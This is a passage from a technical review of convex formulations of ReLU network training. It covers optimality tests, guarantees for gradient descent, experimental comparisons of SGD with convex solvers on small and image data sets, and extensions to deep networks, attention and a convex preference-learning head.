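| m = m* | finitely many isolated points | m = 1: only the single neuron |
| m ≥ m* + 1 | some form continuous families | m = 2: the single neuron, split in any proportion |
| m = M* | at least one is isolated | m = 2: the two-neuron network |
| m ≥ M* + 1 | none are isolated, and paths connect all orderings of the same neurons | m = 3 |
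| m ≥ min(m* + M*, n + 1) | one connected set | m = 3: the single neuron can shrink while the other two grow |

The networks in the connected set agree on the training data but differ elsewhere. At x = 0 the first network outputs 0.95 and the second 0.475, and at x = 10 the second outputs about 4.4. A comparison between gradient descent and a convex solver should use the objective value, because both methods can reach the global minimum with different weights and different predictions on new data.

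The staircase describes where the global minima are, but gradient descent may fail to reach any of them. Eshima and Yamada add that Kim and colleagues do not account for width-dependent scaling factors, which can change the global minima.

### Two tests of a trained network

Mishkin and colleagues note that existing stochastic gradient methods rarely certify that they have reached a stationary point. For a two-layer network with weight decay, we can check this by testing whether |u_j| = |α_j| and βu_j = α_j XᵀD_j z for every neuron, which takes about as much computation as one full gradient step. Deciding whether a stationary network is also a global minimum takes much more work.

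The duality gap measures how far the network could be from the convex optimum. Let G be the largest value of |z·(Xu)_+| over all u of length 1. If G is greater than β, the errors violate the dual constraints, but the scaled list (β/G)z satisfies them and gives the lower bound

(β/G) z·y − ½(β/G)²|z|².

At a stationary point the objective equals z·y − ½|z|², so this lower bound is at least β/G times the objective. The objective is therefore at most G/β times the convex optimum. For the network stuck at 0.70, G/β is 6.8 and the lower bound is 0.186, close to the true optimum of 0.193.

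G is the hardest quantity to compute. Sampling random directions can underestimate G, which would make the lower bound invalid. Sampling can still prove that the network misses the convex optimum, because one direction with |z·(Xu)_+| > β is enough. Replacing G with |z| times the largest singular value of X keeps the bound valid and takes little computation, but for the stuck network it gives a lower bound of only 0.024.

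The other test, from Wang and colleagues, checks the optimality conditions of the full convex program. It merges neurons with the same pattern and sign, converts the network into blocks, and checks for each pattern whether any direction in its cone would lower the loss by more than β per unit of length. This test shows only whether the network is optimal, whereas the duality gap also gives a distance from the optimum.

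Both tests require solving a small convex problem for every activation pattern and output sign. For 100 examples in the plane there are at most 400 such problems, few enough to solve easily, but for 300 examples of rank 10 there can be about 2 × 10¹⁷. Wang and colleagues call their test polynomial in the number of examples, which is true if the rank is fixed. For general data, even deciding whether the all-zero network is optimal is NP-hard, as the MAX-CUT construction from the previous section shows. *Polynomial-Time Solutions for ReLU Network Training* (2023) uses the same dual problem to study how hard it is to approximate the optimal value.

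Both tests are fair only to networks with at least m* neurons.

### A guarantee for gradient descent

Kim and Pilanci combined the stationary-point theorem with their bound on random patterns. They proved that if gradient descent converges to a stationary point, its regularised objective is at most C√(log 2n) times the global minimum. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The inputs are Gaussian, with n/d fixed and d large.
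- Training changes fewer than half of the neurons' starting patterns, and the ones that change are a random selection.

The final network is the optimum of a sampled program that contains at least m/2 of the random starting patterns. Adding patterns cannot raise that optimum, and the earlier theorem bounds the value for m/2 random patterns. This proof does not follow the training path, so it covers any local method that meets the assumptions.

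The constant is the same as for the sampled program, so the guarantee is just as loose and again requires about 14,700 neurons for n = d = 1,000.

The assumption about patterns is harder to accept. Kim and Pilanci support it with a lemma that Li and Liang proved in 2018 for the cross-entropy loss and a limited number of steps. They also counted pattern changes under gradient descent on random data and on MNIST, and found the assumption satisfied. But the argument requires non-zero neurons to still have these patterns at the stationary point. Each pattern in use requires XᵀD_j z to have length exactly β, which is one equation in the n errors. Unless the data have a special structure, the errors can satisfy at most n such equations, so a stationary network in this example has at most 1,000 different patterns, while the assumption requires more than 7,000.

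Most neurons must therefore shrink to zero before training converges, and when a neuron vanishes, its pattern can be lost. The experiments on pattern changes are consistent with this shrinkage, because a run can stop with thousands of patterns long before weight decay has removed the useless neurons. Gradient flow can also miss the best network for a pattern that survives. In the one-neuron example from the first section, a neuron that starts with u = s and α = −s keeps its pattern throughout training, but gradient flow ends at an objective of 1, while the best network with that pattern reaches 0.75. The theorem is best read as conditional evidence that random patterns are often good enough, and it does not establish that ordinary training ends near the optimum.

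### Noisy SGD and the number of directions

In *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*, Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (July 2026) studied which networks training selects, using SGD with weight decay and added Gaussian noise in the mean-field regime. At any fixed noise level, an infinitely wide network with a smoothed and bounded ReLU converges to the same distribution over neurons from any starting weights in a broad class. They then removed the smoothing and let the noise tend to zero.

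In that limit, the input weights and biases lie along finitely many directions, at most one fewer than the number of activation patterns. Each direction has its own three-valued pattern and is on for at least one training example. Wang and colleagues' theorem allows one direction for each pattern and output sign, so the new result is slightly stronger on this point. For neurons that are not exactly at a kink, the stationarity equations also imply that each pattern has only one direction, because two neurons with the same pattern and opposite output signs would have to point in opposite directions and so could not be on for the same examples.

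Liang and colleagues also analyzed two opposite inputs, x₁ and −x₁, with equal targets. If the inputs have length at least 1, the learned function can bend only where x₁·x = ±1. For Kim and colleagues' inputs at ±√3, these points are x = ±0.577, where their two-neuron network bends. The theorem also allows a function with no bends, such as the constant 0.95, so it does not determine which of the two optimal networks noisy SGD selects.

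The bound on the number of directions is loose. For 100 examples with two input dimensions and a bias, it allows 9,901 directions, but 100 neurons are always enough for a global minimum. In an experiment with 1,000 neurons and two input dimensions, SGD with weight decay ended with the neurons pointing in only a few directions.

Wang and colleagues' theorem covers finite networks trained without noise, but the starting weights can leave a network without a needed pattern. Adding noise to training removes the dependence on the starting weights, though the result then requires infinite width and a limit in which the noise vanishes only after training has converged. Liang and colleagues could not prove that this limit exists, so their theorems describe every limit that a sequence of falling noise levels can approach. Chizat's bounds for noisy training allow the time to convergence to grow exponentially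 as the noise falls.

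## What do experiments comparing trained networks with convex optima show?

Trained networks reach the convex optimum more often as they get wider, at least on the few small data sets where researchers have computed the true optimum. For larger data sets, they compare training with a sampled convex program, and SGD often ends at a higher objective value than the program does. Part of that gap arises because some networks had fewer neurons than the program and some training runs had not finished. Closing the gap has not reliably improved accuracy on new data.

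### Five points on a line

Pilanci and Ergen began with five training examples. The inputs are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the targets are 1, −1, 1, 1 and −1, and an extra column of ones gives each neuron a bias. The full convex program for these data has only 40 unknowns. Pilanci and Ergen trained networks of 8, 15 and 50 neurons with SGD on squared error with weight decay, from ten random starts at each width. With 8 neurons, runs got stuck at local minima. More runs reached the optimum as the width increased, though the paper shows this only as curves, without counts.

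With five examples, the critical width is at most 5, so a network of 8 neurons can attain the convex optimum, and the failures do not occur because the network is too small to represent it. Adding neurons probably helps because, as in the (3/4)^m calculation, each one is another chance to start with a useful direction and sign.

We can find the optimum by hand when β is small. The network

f(x) = (8/3) max(−x − 1, 0) + (4/3) max(x + 1, 0) − (2/3) max(½ − x, 0) − (10/3) max(x − ½, 0)

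fits all five targets exactly. It bends at x = −1 and x = ½, and its neurons have a total length of 4√2 + 2√5 = 10.13, so its regularised objective is 10.13β. The dual problem shows that no network does noticeably better. The list

z = β(1.414, −3.723, 1.861, 1.789, −1.342)

satisfies |z·(Xu)_+| ≤ β for every u of length 1, apart from rounding, and gives a lower bound of 10.13β − 12.2β². At β = 0.001, both bounds round to 0.0101.

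Ergen and Pilanci repeated the test in their 2023 paper and gave β as 0.001. The table in the 2020 paper lists a final objective of 0.001 for both SGD and the convex program, which fits β = 0.0001. Either the two papers used different penalties or one of them contains an error. The 2020 table has only one entry for SGD, so it does not show how far above the optimum the failed runs ended.

### Other small problems with a known optimum

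Pilanci and Ergen's next data set has 50 points in the plane with labels +1 and −1. They used the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), which is zero for examples classified correctly with a margin of at least 1. They trained a network of 50 neurons, wide enough to attain the optimum for 50 examples, by SGD with batches of 25 from ten random starts. Most runs ended slightly above the optimum. In their table, the objective is 0.0032 for the trained network and 0.0026 for the full convex program, a gap of 23%. A sampled program with 50 random patterns reached 0.0028.

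The convex solver was also faster, taking 1.5 seconds on the sampled program and 118 seconds on the full one, compared with 890 seconds for training.

They then made the problem harder by placing a negative example close to some positive ones. All ten SGD runs stalled at objective values well above those of both the full and the sampled convex programs. Pilanci and Ergen do not report a search over SGD step sizes in any of these tests, so better tuning might have brought some runs closer to the optimum.

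SGD did much better on a convolutional network without ReLUs. Pilanci and Ergen trained a network with 30 filters of length 10 on 387 CIFAR-10 images, using batches of 60 and five random starts. All five runs converged to the convex program's objective (0.804 for training and 0.803 for the program), and the filters were almost identical. This training problem is still non-convex because each filter multiplies an output weight, but a linear network has no activation patterns, so a run cannot fail because a necessary pattern is missing.

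### Sampled programs and unequal widths

For most larger data sets, the full convex program is too big to solve, so experiments compare networks with the optimum of a sampled program. A network that ends above this optimum is known to have missed its own global minimum only if it has at least as many neurons as the sampled program's solution, and several comparisons do not meet this condition.

In one experiment, Pilanci and Ergen used 106 images from two CIFAR-10 classes, with 100 input dimensions and the hinge loss. They trained a 12-neuron network by SGD from ten initializations and solved three convex programs, each with a different sample of activation patterns.

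| Method | Activation patterns | Objective | Test accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | those that training reaches | 0.0042 | 62.75% | 625 s |
| Alg1 | those of the trained network, plus random ones | 0.0022 | 66.80% | 108 s |
| Alg2 | those of the starting weights | 0.0032 | 60.15% | 6 s |
| Alg3 | those of the starting weights, plus altered copies | 0.0032 | 60.20% | 12 s |

Alg1 cut the objective almost in half. However, a convex program has two blocks per pattern, one for each output sign, so Alg2 can build a network of up to 24 neurons from 12 patterns, and Alg1 can build a larger one. With 106 examples, the optimum may need up to 106 neurons, so a network of 12 neurons may be unable to reach 0.0022. The table does not separate SGD's failures from the effect of the narrow network.

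Alg1 uses the patterns of a trained network, so its 108 seconds are in addition to the 625 seconds SGD needs.

The same limits apply to the results on three regression data sets: Boston Housing with 400 examples, and Kinematics and Bank with 4,000 each. Pilanci and Ergen again used 12 neurons and ran SGD five times per data set. Alg1 reached the lowest objective and the lowest test error.

Ergen and Pilanci trained a wider network to predict each value of an electrocardiogram from the previous three. They used 2,393 examples, 50 neurons and β = 0.005. With batches of 100, SGD's objective stayed above the convex program's at every step size they tried, and the trained network predicted new data poorly. They describe the program's value as optimal. But 2,393 examples of rank 3 allow up to 5.7 million patterns, or 34 million unknowns, far too many for the general-purpose solver they used. Unless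 the recordings produce far fewer patterns, that value must come from a program that includes only a sample of the possible patterns.

### Ten runs at width 100

Mishkin and colleagues designed a test in which the network can certainly fit the data. They drew 250 random training examples in 50 dimensions and labelled them with a random network of 100 neurons. Then they trained new networks of the same width from ten random starts, using SGD with batches of 25.

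Of the ten training runs, one diverged and nine converged, meaning the gradient norm fell below 0.001. Four of the nine had a higher objective than the others and misclassified some training examples. All ten runs of the convex solver had nearly identical curves and classified every training example correctly.

Since five SGD runs succeeded, width was probably not the obstacle for the other four. The step size may have contributed. Mishkin and colleagues tried seven values and kept 10, which converged fastest. A smaller step might have converged more slowly but failed less often, and the divergent run suggests that 10 was close to the largest stable step size.

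The convex program's patterns included every one that the SGD runs had passed through, so the solver was certain to match or beat SGD. It is more informative that some SGD runs ended well above a value that others reached. This test does not show how a solver with only random patterns would have done.

### The 438 problems

The largest comparison comes from the same paper. Mishkin and colleagues paired each of 73 data sets from the UCI repository, a public collection of mostly small data sets, with six strengths of weight decay between 10⁻⁵ and 0.1, giving 438 training problems. They dropped those for which the all-zero network is optimal.

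The baselines were tuned more thoroughly than in the earlier tests. SGD and Adam were run with seven step sizes from 0.001 to 10 and three random seeds, and the best run was kept for each problem. The step size was halved every 100 epochs (passes through the data) because this schedule worked much better than the standard ones. The convex solvers ran with default settings. The trained network had as many neurons as the convex solution had non-zero blocks, so its width could not put it at a disadvantage.

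A problem counted as solved if a method's objective was at most twice the lowest value any method found. On ordinary ReLU networks, the convex solver was faster and solved 25% more problems than the best baseline. On gated ReLU networks, whose activation patterns are fixed, the convex solver solved half of the problems about a hundred times faster than SGD or Adam.

A factor of two is a loose standard, because a method can meet it on every problem without reaching a global minimum on any of them. Mishkin and colleagues also tried limits of 1.5 and 1.1 times the lowest value, and the order of SGD, Adam and their convex solvers did not change. At 1.1, almost every method solved fewer problems, including the convex solvers. The lowest value is only the best that any of the methods found, with patterns drawn from a few thousand random vectors, so none of these results measures the distance to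 the true optimum.

When SGD fails the test, it may be because the step size shrinks before weight decay has had enough effect. If a neuron is off for every training example, only the penalty changes its weights, and each SGD step of size η multiplies them by 1 − ηβ. Batches of a tenth of the data give ten steps per epoch. If the step size starts at 10 and halves every 100 epochs, the step sizes sum to at most 20,000, however long training lasts. At β = 10⁻⁵, the neuron's weights therefore keep at least e^(−0.2), or about 82%, of their starting size.

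The convex solvers start with every block at zero, so they have no useless neurons to remove. When weight decay is weak, the penalty can make up most of the objective. Plain SGD could then end at more than twice the best value even if it had fitted the data well and had all the right patterns. For SGD, the comparison therefore partly measures how fast the method shrinks its starting weights, rather than where gradient descent finally stops. Adam rescales its steps, so the same limit on shrinking speed does not apply to it.

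### Unfinished training or missing patterns?

Wang and colleagues' theorem helps distinguish incomplete training from missing activation patterns, because it shows that a stationary network is already the best one for its own patterns. We can therefore solve the convex program with only the trained network's patterns and compare the objectives. If the objective falls, training had not reached a stationary point, unless some neuron lies exactly on a boundary between patterns. If it stays the same, any remaining gap to the global minimum comes from patterns the network lacks.

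Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026) ran this test in *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks*, although they intended it as a way to improve trained networks. The paper is mainly about making networks less sensitive to small changes in the input, but one experiment uses ordinary weight decay with β = 0.001. They trained networks of 100 neurons with SGD, ten times on each of five regression data sets, then solved the convex program with each network's own patterns and output signs, which keeps the number of neurons at 100.

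They also tried a version closer to Pilanci and Ergen's method. This version uses a random half of the trained network's patterns, each with both output signs, so it also has at most 100 neurons. The table gives the average change from the SGD objective.

| Data set | All 100 patterns, with their signs | 50 of the patterns, with both signs |
|---|---|---|
| servo | 23.7% lower | 14.0% lower |
| machine | 9.7% lower | 5.6% lower |
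| rastrigin (synthetic) | 3.9% lower | 13.1% higher |
| solar | 3.8% lower | 3.2% higher |
| wine | 1.6% lower | 75.6% higher |

The middle column can never show an increase, because the trained network is a candidate solution of that program. On the servo data, SGD's final objective was about 31% higher than a value it could have reached without changing any activation pattern. Longer training or smaller final steps should close most of this gap. On the wine data, only 1.6% remained to be gained this way.

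The last column shows that sampled programs can be unreliable benchmarks. With half of the patterns that SGD had found, the convex optimum was worse than the trained network on three of the five data sets. Both columns use the same number of neurons, so the difference comes from the choice of patterns. About 30 random patterns were enough in Kim and Pilanci's example with random inputs, but the wine result shows that a small set can be much less adequate on real data, even when every pattern in it comes from a trained network.

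In one of Pilanci and Ergen's experiments, the gap seems to come from missing activation patterns instead. They trained a convolutional network with 50 filters on 195 CIFAR-10 images from five starting points. The convex program combined the trained network's patterns with others obtained by grouping similar image patches into 50 clusters, and it reached a lower objective than the trained network. For the patterns the two shared, the program's neurons matched the trained ones, so Pilanci and Ergen attribute the difference to the added patterns. In this case, gradient descent had found nearly the best weights for the patterns it had.

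Yin and Lesage-Landry, at Polytechnique Montréal, had no coauthors from the Stanford group that developed the convex reformulation. They confirm that SGD often fails to fully minimise the objective, but they did not rerun the Stanford experiments or compute a true optimum. Bai and colleagues at Berkeley also developed their own solver, and too used far fewer patterns than training examples. Only the Stanford group produced the exact comparisons on small data and the 438-problem study described here.

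In 2025, Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci compared sparse training in the convex formulation with pruning, which trains a large network and then removes weights. The convex method often did better and used less memory. Because the experiment compares two ways of finding a sparse network, it does not show how close ordinary training comes to a convex optimum.

### Image data sets

The comparisons on full image data sets are the furthest from the theory because they report test accuracy for convex programs with a few thousand sampled activation patterns.

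| Data | Network | Convex program | Gradient training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | gated ReLU, 5,000 neurons | 97.6% | 97.2% to 98.0% | Mishkin and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | gated ReLU, 4,000 neurons | 56.4% | 50.1% to 54.3% | Mishkin and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ReLU, 4,096 neurons | 56.9% | 54.2% | Ergen and Pilanci |
| Fashion-MNIST | ReLU, 4,096 neurons | 90.6% | 90.0% | Ergen and Pilanci |
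| CIFAR-100 | ReLU, 512 neurons | 26.8% | 20.0% | Ergen and Pilanci |

The first two rows concern gated networks, which cannot lose a pattern during training. The convex and non-convex versions also had the same patterns available. The test therefore leaves out the main reason gradient descent gets stuck on ordinary ReLU networks.

Mishkin and colleagues trained the gated networks with SGD, Adam and Adagrad. For each, they tried step sizes of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 and chose the best on held-out training images. On both data sets, SGD did best with 1 and the other two with 0.01. These values are at the ends of the range, so a wider search might well have found better ones. Adam's usual default is 0.001, a tenth of the smallest value they tried.

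Weight decay was chosen separately for each method. On CIFAR-10 it was 10⁻⁶ for the convex solver, 10⁻⁵ for SGD and 10⁻⁴ for Adam. This is a reasonable way to compare accuracy, but the three methods were then minimising different objectives, so the accuracies do not show which of them came closest to its global minimum.

Ergen and Pilanci used ordinary ReLU networks and searched over step sizes for both the network and the convex program, but they changed the convex problem in three ways to make it manageable. They replaced weight decay on the output weights with the squared sum of their absolute values, which lets the program split into a separate problem for each class. They replaced the cone constraints with a penalty of weight 0.01, so a solution may violate the constraints, in which case no ReLU network attains its objective value. They also solved the resulting program with SGD, Adagrad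 or Adam, so nothing guarantees that they reached its optimum.

The split by class also gives the convex model many more weights. On CIFAR-10 it has 252 million (10 classes × 4,096 patterns × 2 signs × 3,072 input dimensions), while the network that Ergen and Pilanci compared it with has 12.6 million. A network might need as many as 81,920 neurons to represent every solution of the convex program. The convex model's size may therefore explain the lower objective and higher accuracy that Ergen and Pilanci report for it.

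On Fashion-MNIST, Adam on the ordinary network did about as well as the convex model. The clearest gain was on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and where the split multiplies the number of weights most. Changing the input features made a much larger difference than changing the optimisation. When Ergen and Pilanci replaced the raw CIFAR-10 pixels with features from clusters of image patches, accuracy rose from 56.9% to 81.6% for the convex model and from 54.2% to 77.7% for the trained network.

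### Does a lower objective mean better test accuracy?

The objective measures the fit to the training data and the size of the weights, so a lower value does not guarantee better accuracy on new data. In Pilanci and Ergen's test on 106 images, Alg1 had both the lowest objective and the highest accuracy. But Alg2 and Alg3 were about 2.5 percentage points less accurate than SGD, even though their objective was lower (0.0032 against 0.0042).

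Mishkin and colleagues made a broader comparison on 20 UCI data sets. They used cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training data to test each setting, to choose the weight decay for every method and the step size for SGD and Adam. Then they retrained each method five times and reported the median test accuracy. The results for ordinary ReLU networks are as follows.

| Convex solver compared with | Convex better | Equal | Convex worse |
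|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| SGD | 10 | 2 | 8 |

Most of the differences are small, and neither the convex solvers nor gradient training has a real advantage. The methods did not all use the same weight decay, so the table compares complete training procedures. In these results, a solver with a guarantee for its sampled program did not predict better than well-tuned gradient training.

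Another of their experiments comes closer to isolating the effect of the objective. They fixed β at 0.01, solved the gated problem with 1,000 random patterns, and converted the solution into an ordinary ReLU network by cone decomposition, which keeps the training loss the same but increases the norms of the weights. For comparison, they also directly solved the constrained ReLU program, whose solution has the lowest objective possible with its patterns.

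The converted networks had a total weight length between about 5 and 390 times that of the direct solution, so they were far from optimal. Their test accuracy was still at least as high on 19 of the 28 data sets that Mishkin and colleagues list, and strictly higher on 15. On oocytes, a data set of cell images, the converted network had a total length of 11,900 against 85 for the direct solution, and a test accuracy of 79.1% against 74.2%. Mishkin and colleagues did not tune β here, so 0.01 may have been too strong or too weak for some of these data sets. Even so, a large increase in the regularised objective did not consistently reduce test accuracy.

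The number of sampled patterns also mattered little for accuracy. Mishkin and colleagues solved programs with 10, 100 and 1,000 random patterns on ten data sets at 30 strengths of weight decay. The random choice of patterns caused a significant spread in accuracy on only one data set. Accuracy clearly depended on the strength of weight decay and was highest at intermediate values.

Ergen and Pilanci compared the test accuracy of SGD and the convex program on 90 UCI data sets with fewer than 5,000 examples each, at β = 0.001. They used networks of 10, 50 and 200 neurons and tuned SGD's step size on validation data. The gap shrank as the width grew, and at 200 neurons the two methods had similar accuracy on most data sets. Wider networks also reached the optimal objective more often in the experiment on five points.

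In Mishkin and colleagues' experiments, gradient training sometimes failed where the convex solver did not. On a data set of fetal heart measurements, Adam's median accuracy over five retrained ReLU networks was 36.5%, compared with 88.9% for SGD and 89.9% for the convex solver. On a data set of proteins from the bacterium *E. coli*, SGD on gated networks had a median accuracy of 4.5%, compared with 79.1% for Adam and 82.1% for the convex solver. Both failures occurred when the networks were retrained on the full training set, using settings that had performed well in cross-validation.

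## How much of this holds for deep networks and large models?

Only part of it holds. Exact convex programs exist for some deeper networks, but they need a different architecture and weight penalty, and their size grows much faster with the amount of data. For large language models, nobody can compute the lowest possible loss. The best evidence comes from training the same model on the same data with different optimisers, which shows that many runs end above the global minimum.

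### Why a third layer breaks the argument

The two-layer convex program works because weight decay is proportional to a neuron's strength once the neuron splits that strength between its two layers in the best way. In a chain of L layers with sizes a_1, …, a_L, the strength t is the product of the sizes. The penalty ½ Σ_l a_l² is smallest when all the sizes are equal, and its value is then (L/2)t^(2/L). This is t for L = 2, but 1.5t^(2/3) for L = 3. Replacing one three-layer chain with two chains of half the strength leaves the output unchanged but raises the penalty by 26%. This penalty therefore does not fit into a convex problem, where the objective at a half-and-half mixture of two solutions never exceeds the average of their objectives.

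Wang, Ergen and Pilanci (2021), in *Parallel Deep Neural Networks Have Zero Duality Gap*, worked out the consequence for linear networks, which have no ReLU. They looked for the smallest weights that fit the data exactly. If a three-layer linear network has to copy two independent inputs to two outputs, and its first layer has size at most 1, their formulas give a minimum of 2.83 but a dual lower bound of only 2. With two layers the bounds agree. (The paper states that the gap vanishes when all the singular values of the target map are equal, as they are here. By its own formulas, that is true only if there is a single non-zero singular value.)

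Two changes close the gap. The first is a parallel architecture, in which many separate networks process the same input and only their outputs are added. A convex problem has to allow mixtures of networks, and a mixture of two deep networks is the two placed side by side. Two-layer networks already have this form, because each neuron is a small network. The second change is to penalise the L-th power of each layer's size instead of the square. The smallest penalty for a chain of strength t is then (L/2)t, which is proportional to t again.

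Wang and colleagues proved in 2021 that, with both changes, ReLU networks of any depth have zero duality gap if they have enough parallel branches. For N examples and K outputs, KN + 1 branches are always enough, so 1,000 examples and ten classes require at most 10,001 separate deep networks. For standard three-layer ReLU networks, they proved a zero gap only when all inputs lie on one line through the origin. Nobody has found an exact convex program for a standard deep ReLU network with ordinary weight decay and general data.

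### Three-layer sub-networks and their patterns

Ergen and Pilanci (2021), in *Global Optimality Beyond Two Layers*, wrote out the full convex program for three-layer networks. Each sub-network has m₁ neurons in its first hidden layer, one neuron in its second, and one output weight. Weight decay applies only to the last two layers, while the first layer's weights must have norm at most 1. At most n + 1 sub-networks are needed for n examples.

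The program lists combinations of patterns from both hidden layers, so the counts multiply. As in the two-layer program, five examples in the plane allow at most ten patterns for a first-layer neuron. Each first-layer neuron also feeds the next layer with a positive or negative sign, so three of them have up to 20³ = 8,000 combinations. The second-layer neuron can have up to 2⁵ = 32 patterns for each combination, which makes up to 256,000 cases, some of which differ only in the order of the first-layer neurons.

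For data of rank r, Ergen and Pilanci give the solver's cost as at most of order

d³m₁³n^(3(m₁+1)r).

With r = 2 and m₁ = 3, doubling the number of examples multiplies this bound by about 17 million, compared with 64 for a two-layer network. The real bound is probably worse, because the derivation gives a second-layer pattern count of order n^(2m₁r), but the cost formula uses n^(m₁r). With more layers, the exponent contains the product of the hidden widths. At rank 10, two hidden layers of ten neurons each give the next layer a pattern count of order n^1000.

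On five synthetic examples, SGD tended to get stuck when there were few sub-networks, but all five runs reached the convex optimum when there were more. This matches the two-layer results. Ergen and Pilanci also compared SGD with the convex program on six small UCI data sets, using ten sub-networks with m₁ = 7. The convex program reached a lower objective on all six, by 2% on one and by more than half on another, and a lower test error on five. One of these data sets has 106 examples in nine dimensions, which allows more than 500 billion patterns for a single first-layer neuron, so its convex value almost certainly comes from only a sample of them. Ten sub-networks may also be too few for SGD to reach the convex optimum.

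Ergen and Pilanci acknowledge that a sub-network with one neuron in its second hidden layer is closer to a two-layer network in what it can express. In a second paper, *Path Regularization* (2021), they removed that restriction by changing the penalty again. They multiply the squared weights along each path from input to output, add up these products within a sub-network, and take the square root. The convex program is exact for this penalty, and a standard deep network is the special case of a single sub-network. But one sub-network is generally not enough to reach the convex optimum, just as one neuron is generally not enough in a two-layer network.

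That paper also extends the low-rank approximation described earlier. For the same kind of loss, the guaranteed factor is (1 + √(m₁m₂)σ/β)², where m₂ is the width of the second hidden layer and σ is the largest discarded singular value. With σ = 1, β = 0.1, ten neurons in the first hidden layer and one in the second, the factor is about 1,060, compared with 121 for a two-layer network.

Other convex forms avoid listing patterns but are hard to solve because they require optimizing over completely positive matrices. Prakhya and colleagues used this approach for two layers, and *Towards Provable and Scalable Training of Quantized Neural Networks with Ising Optimization* (2025) uses it for networks of any depth whose weights can take only a limited set of values. Exact training still takes more than polynomial time in general. *Exact Convex Reformulations of Linear Neural Networks via Completely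 Positive Lifting* (2026) treats deep linear networks, for which an ordinary regression method already finds the best predictor.

### Attention layers

Transformers, the networks behind large language models, contain attention layers. An attention layer replaces each token (a piece of text) with a weighted average of all the tokens, and computes the weights from the tokens themselves using the softmax function.

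Ergen, Neyshabur and Mehta (2022), in *Convexifying Transformers*, replaced the softmax with a learned table of averaging weights. They argue that this keeps the structure of attention, because for any single input some table gives the same result as the softmax. However, their model uses the same table for every input, so unlike softmax attention it cannot attend to different positions in different sentences. With one output and no further layers, the convex program fits a linear model with a penalty on the Euclidean norm of each token position's weight vector. Adding a ReLU layer requires the gated version of the ReLU.

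In a small test on data taken from BERT, an older language model, the convex model reached a lower objective and a lower test error than standard attention. The two models compute different functions, so this does not show that training failed to find the global minimum for standard attention.

*Unraveling Attention via Convex Duality* (2022) lets the averaging weights depend on the input but replaces the softmax with a linear function or a ReLU. The linear version has an exact convex program if there are enough attention heads, which are parallel copies of the layer. With d features and c outputs, the smaller of d² and dc is enough, or 1,000 heads for d = 100 and c = 10. Softmax attention has no exact program.

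### A proof for a different training method

*Block Coordinate Descent for Neural Networks Provably Finds Global Minima* (Akiyama, 2025) proves convergence to zero training loss for networks of any depth, using a method that trains one layer at a time. For each example, the method gives every hidden layer an adjustable vector V that stands in for the layer's output. The objective is the output error plus a penalty for each mismatch between V and what the layer actually computes. Starting from the output layer, the algorithm alternates between adjusting a layer's weights and adjusting the vectors feeding into it, using gradient steps on that layer's term alone.

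The proof requires an activation whose slope never falls below a positive constant, such as leaky ReLU. It also requires linearly independent inputs, so there can be no more examples than input dimensions. All hidden layers have the same width, which does not have to grow with the number of examples.

These conditions make the problem much easier. The activation is invertible, and at the start the algorithm clips the singular values of the later weight matrices to between ¾ and 5/4, which makes those between hidden layers invertible. We can therefore work backward from a desired output, one layer at a time. Finding the first layer's weights then only requires solving linear equations, which have a solution because the inputs are linearly independent. Chatterjee's theorem for gradient descent, described earlier, relies on almost the same conditions.

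For ordinary ReLU networks, Akiyama uses skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The modified algorithm also sets negative entries of V to zero and keeps the output weights fixed. The convergence rate then depends on the output weights having substantial positive and negative parts. With δ = 1%, Akiyama's bound guarantees this only for widths above about 170, but the experiments used a width of 30.

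Those experiments used four hidden layers and 500 examples in 600 dimensions. The loss fell steadily for both activations, but the leaky ReLU network stalled at a loss of about 0.001 without clipping, and the ReLU network did not converge without skip connections.

Akiyama's theorem does not settle whether gradient descent finds a global minimum. In ordinary training, a hidden layer's output is always exactly what the earlier layers compute, so gradient descent cannot pass through the mismatched states that block coordinate descent uses. A network can therefore have a spurious minimum in its original loss and still be trainable by block coordinate descent. The theorem is also about reaching zero training loss without weight decay. Do, Hannibal and Jentzen (2024), in *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning*, proved that SGD and Adam can fail to converge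 to global minimisers when they train deep ReLU networks.

Proofs for gradient-based training of deep networks outside the kernel regime add noise or take the network size to infinity. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues, 2026) analyses finite networks with smooth activations, weight decay and noise added to gradient flow. It proves that the expected training loss falls exponentially to a floor, even though the weights may move far from their starting values. Lowering the noise temperature lowers the floor in proportion but requires a wider network. For 1,000 well-separated examples, a floor of around 0.01 would need a width on the order of 10⁸, ignoring constants and logarithms. The weight decay weakens along with the noise, so this is again a result about the training loss.

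*Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (Barboni, de Hoop and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in the limit of infinitely many layers and heads, gradient flow reaches a global minimum if the tangent kernel is positive at the start and the starting loss is small enough.

### Convex training on top of a large model

Convex training is more practical for small networks added to large models. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (Feng and Pilanci, 2026) uses it for preference learning, which adjusts a language model towards answers that people prefer. Its method, COALA, freezes the language model and trains a two-layer ReLU network, or head, on the model's internal features to score which of two answers is better.

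Training first fits the head by using an ADMM solver on a sampled convex program with squared error. It then freezes the head's input weights and retrains only its output weights on the preference pairs, which is a convex logistic regression. Each stage has a convergence guarantee, but the final head does not minimise a single objective over both of its layers. Feng and Pilanci call the loss from sampling patterns negligible, citing Kim and Pilanci's theorem, but the theorem's guarantee is too loose to show this.

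They compared COALA with three methods that update the language model itself. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains on example answers. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) raises the probability of preferred answers relative to a frozen copy of the model, and ORPO does not use that copy. The tests covered six models and four data sets. The table gives results for the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. The win rates come from an automated judge that compares each answer with one from GPT-4 and corrects for length.

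| Method | Tutoring dialogues | IMDb film reviews | UltraFeedback | Compute relative to DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COALA | 40.9% | 27.6% | 20.6% | 18% |
| DPO | 40.7% | 21.8% | 18.9% | 100% |
| ORPO | 23.9% | 12.1% | 12.9% | 120% |
| SFT | 10.9% | 8.2% | 7.4% | 28% |

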